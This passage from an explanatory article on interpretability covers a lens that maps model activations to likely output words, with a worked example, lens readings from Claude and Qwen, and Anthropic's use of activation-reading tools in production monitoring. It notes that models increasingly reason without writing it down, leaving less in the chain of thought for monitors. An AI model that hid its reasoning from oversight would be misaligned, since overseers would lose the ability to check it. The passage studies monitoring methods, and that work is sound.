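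The derivative, averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts, measures how a small change to the activation at token t would affect the final layer at that token or a later one, t′. W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Suppose the unembedding row for "Wait" is (2, −1), as in the first section's example, and the activation is (1, 4). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Wait" a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J turns the activation into (4, 1), and the score becomes 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7.

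While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. Two other examples are closer to backtracking. When the researchers started a model's response with text that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid, the lens showed "damn". Both look like reactions to something going wrong, and a similar reaction might come before a "Wait".

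At −4006, the last few layers would be the least useful, because there the lens mostly shows the next token. If "Wait" were at the top of the lens's list in those layers, we would learn only what Qwen was about to write. "Wrong" or "sign" in the middle layers would be more interesting, provided they ranked higher than at similar proposals where Qwen committed.

The lens is a fixed calculation, so its output is much less open to fabrication than a language model's, but it also explains much less. "Sign" could be on the list because the activation reflects doubt about a sign or because Qwen has just processed one, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Researchers can test what a word contributes by swapping the components for two words and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If swapping "wrong" with "correct" made Qwen commit more often at proposals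 where "wrong" had ranked high without any steering, that would be better evidence than either result alone.

In *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and then combines the matrices, largely discarding groups that give poor results. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary, but they have released the code and the lenses, so trying it on backtracks should take much less compute than training an NLA.

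### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team now focuses less on fully explaining how networks compute and more on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitoring on tools that put activations into words, but the team considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

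A monitor can get details wrong and still be useful if it flags the right transcripts for review. An explanation of the −4006 turn depends on the details, so the same tools are probably further from being good enough to provide one.

The focus has changed partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If this trend continues, the chain of thought will contain less of the reasoning, and methods that read activations could overtake text-only baselines without becoming more accurate.
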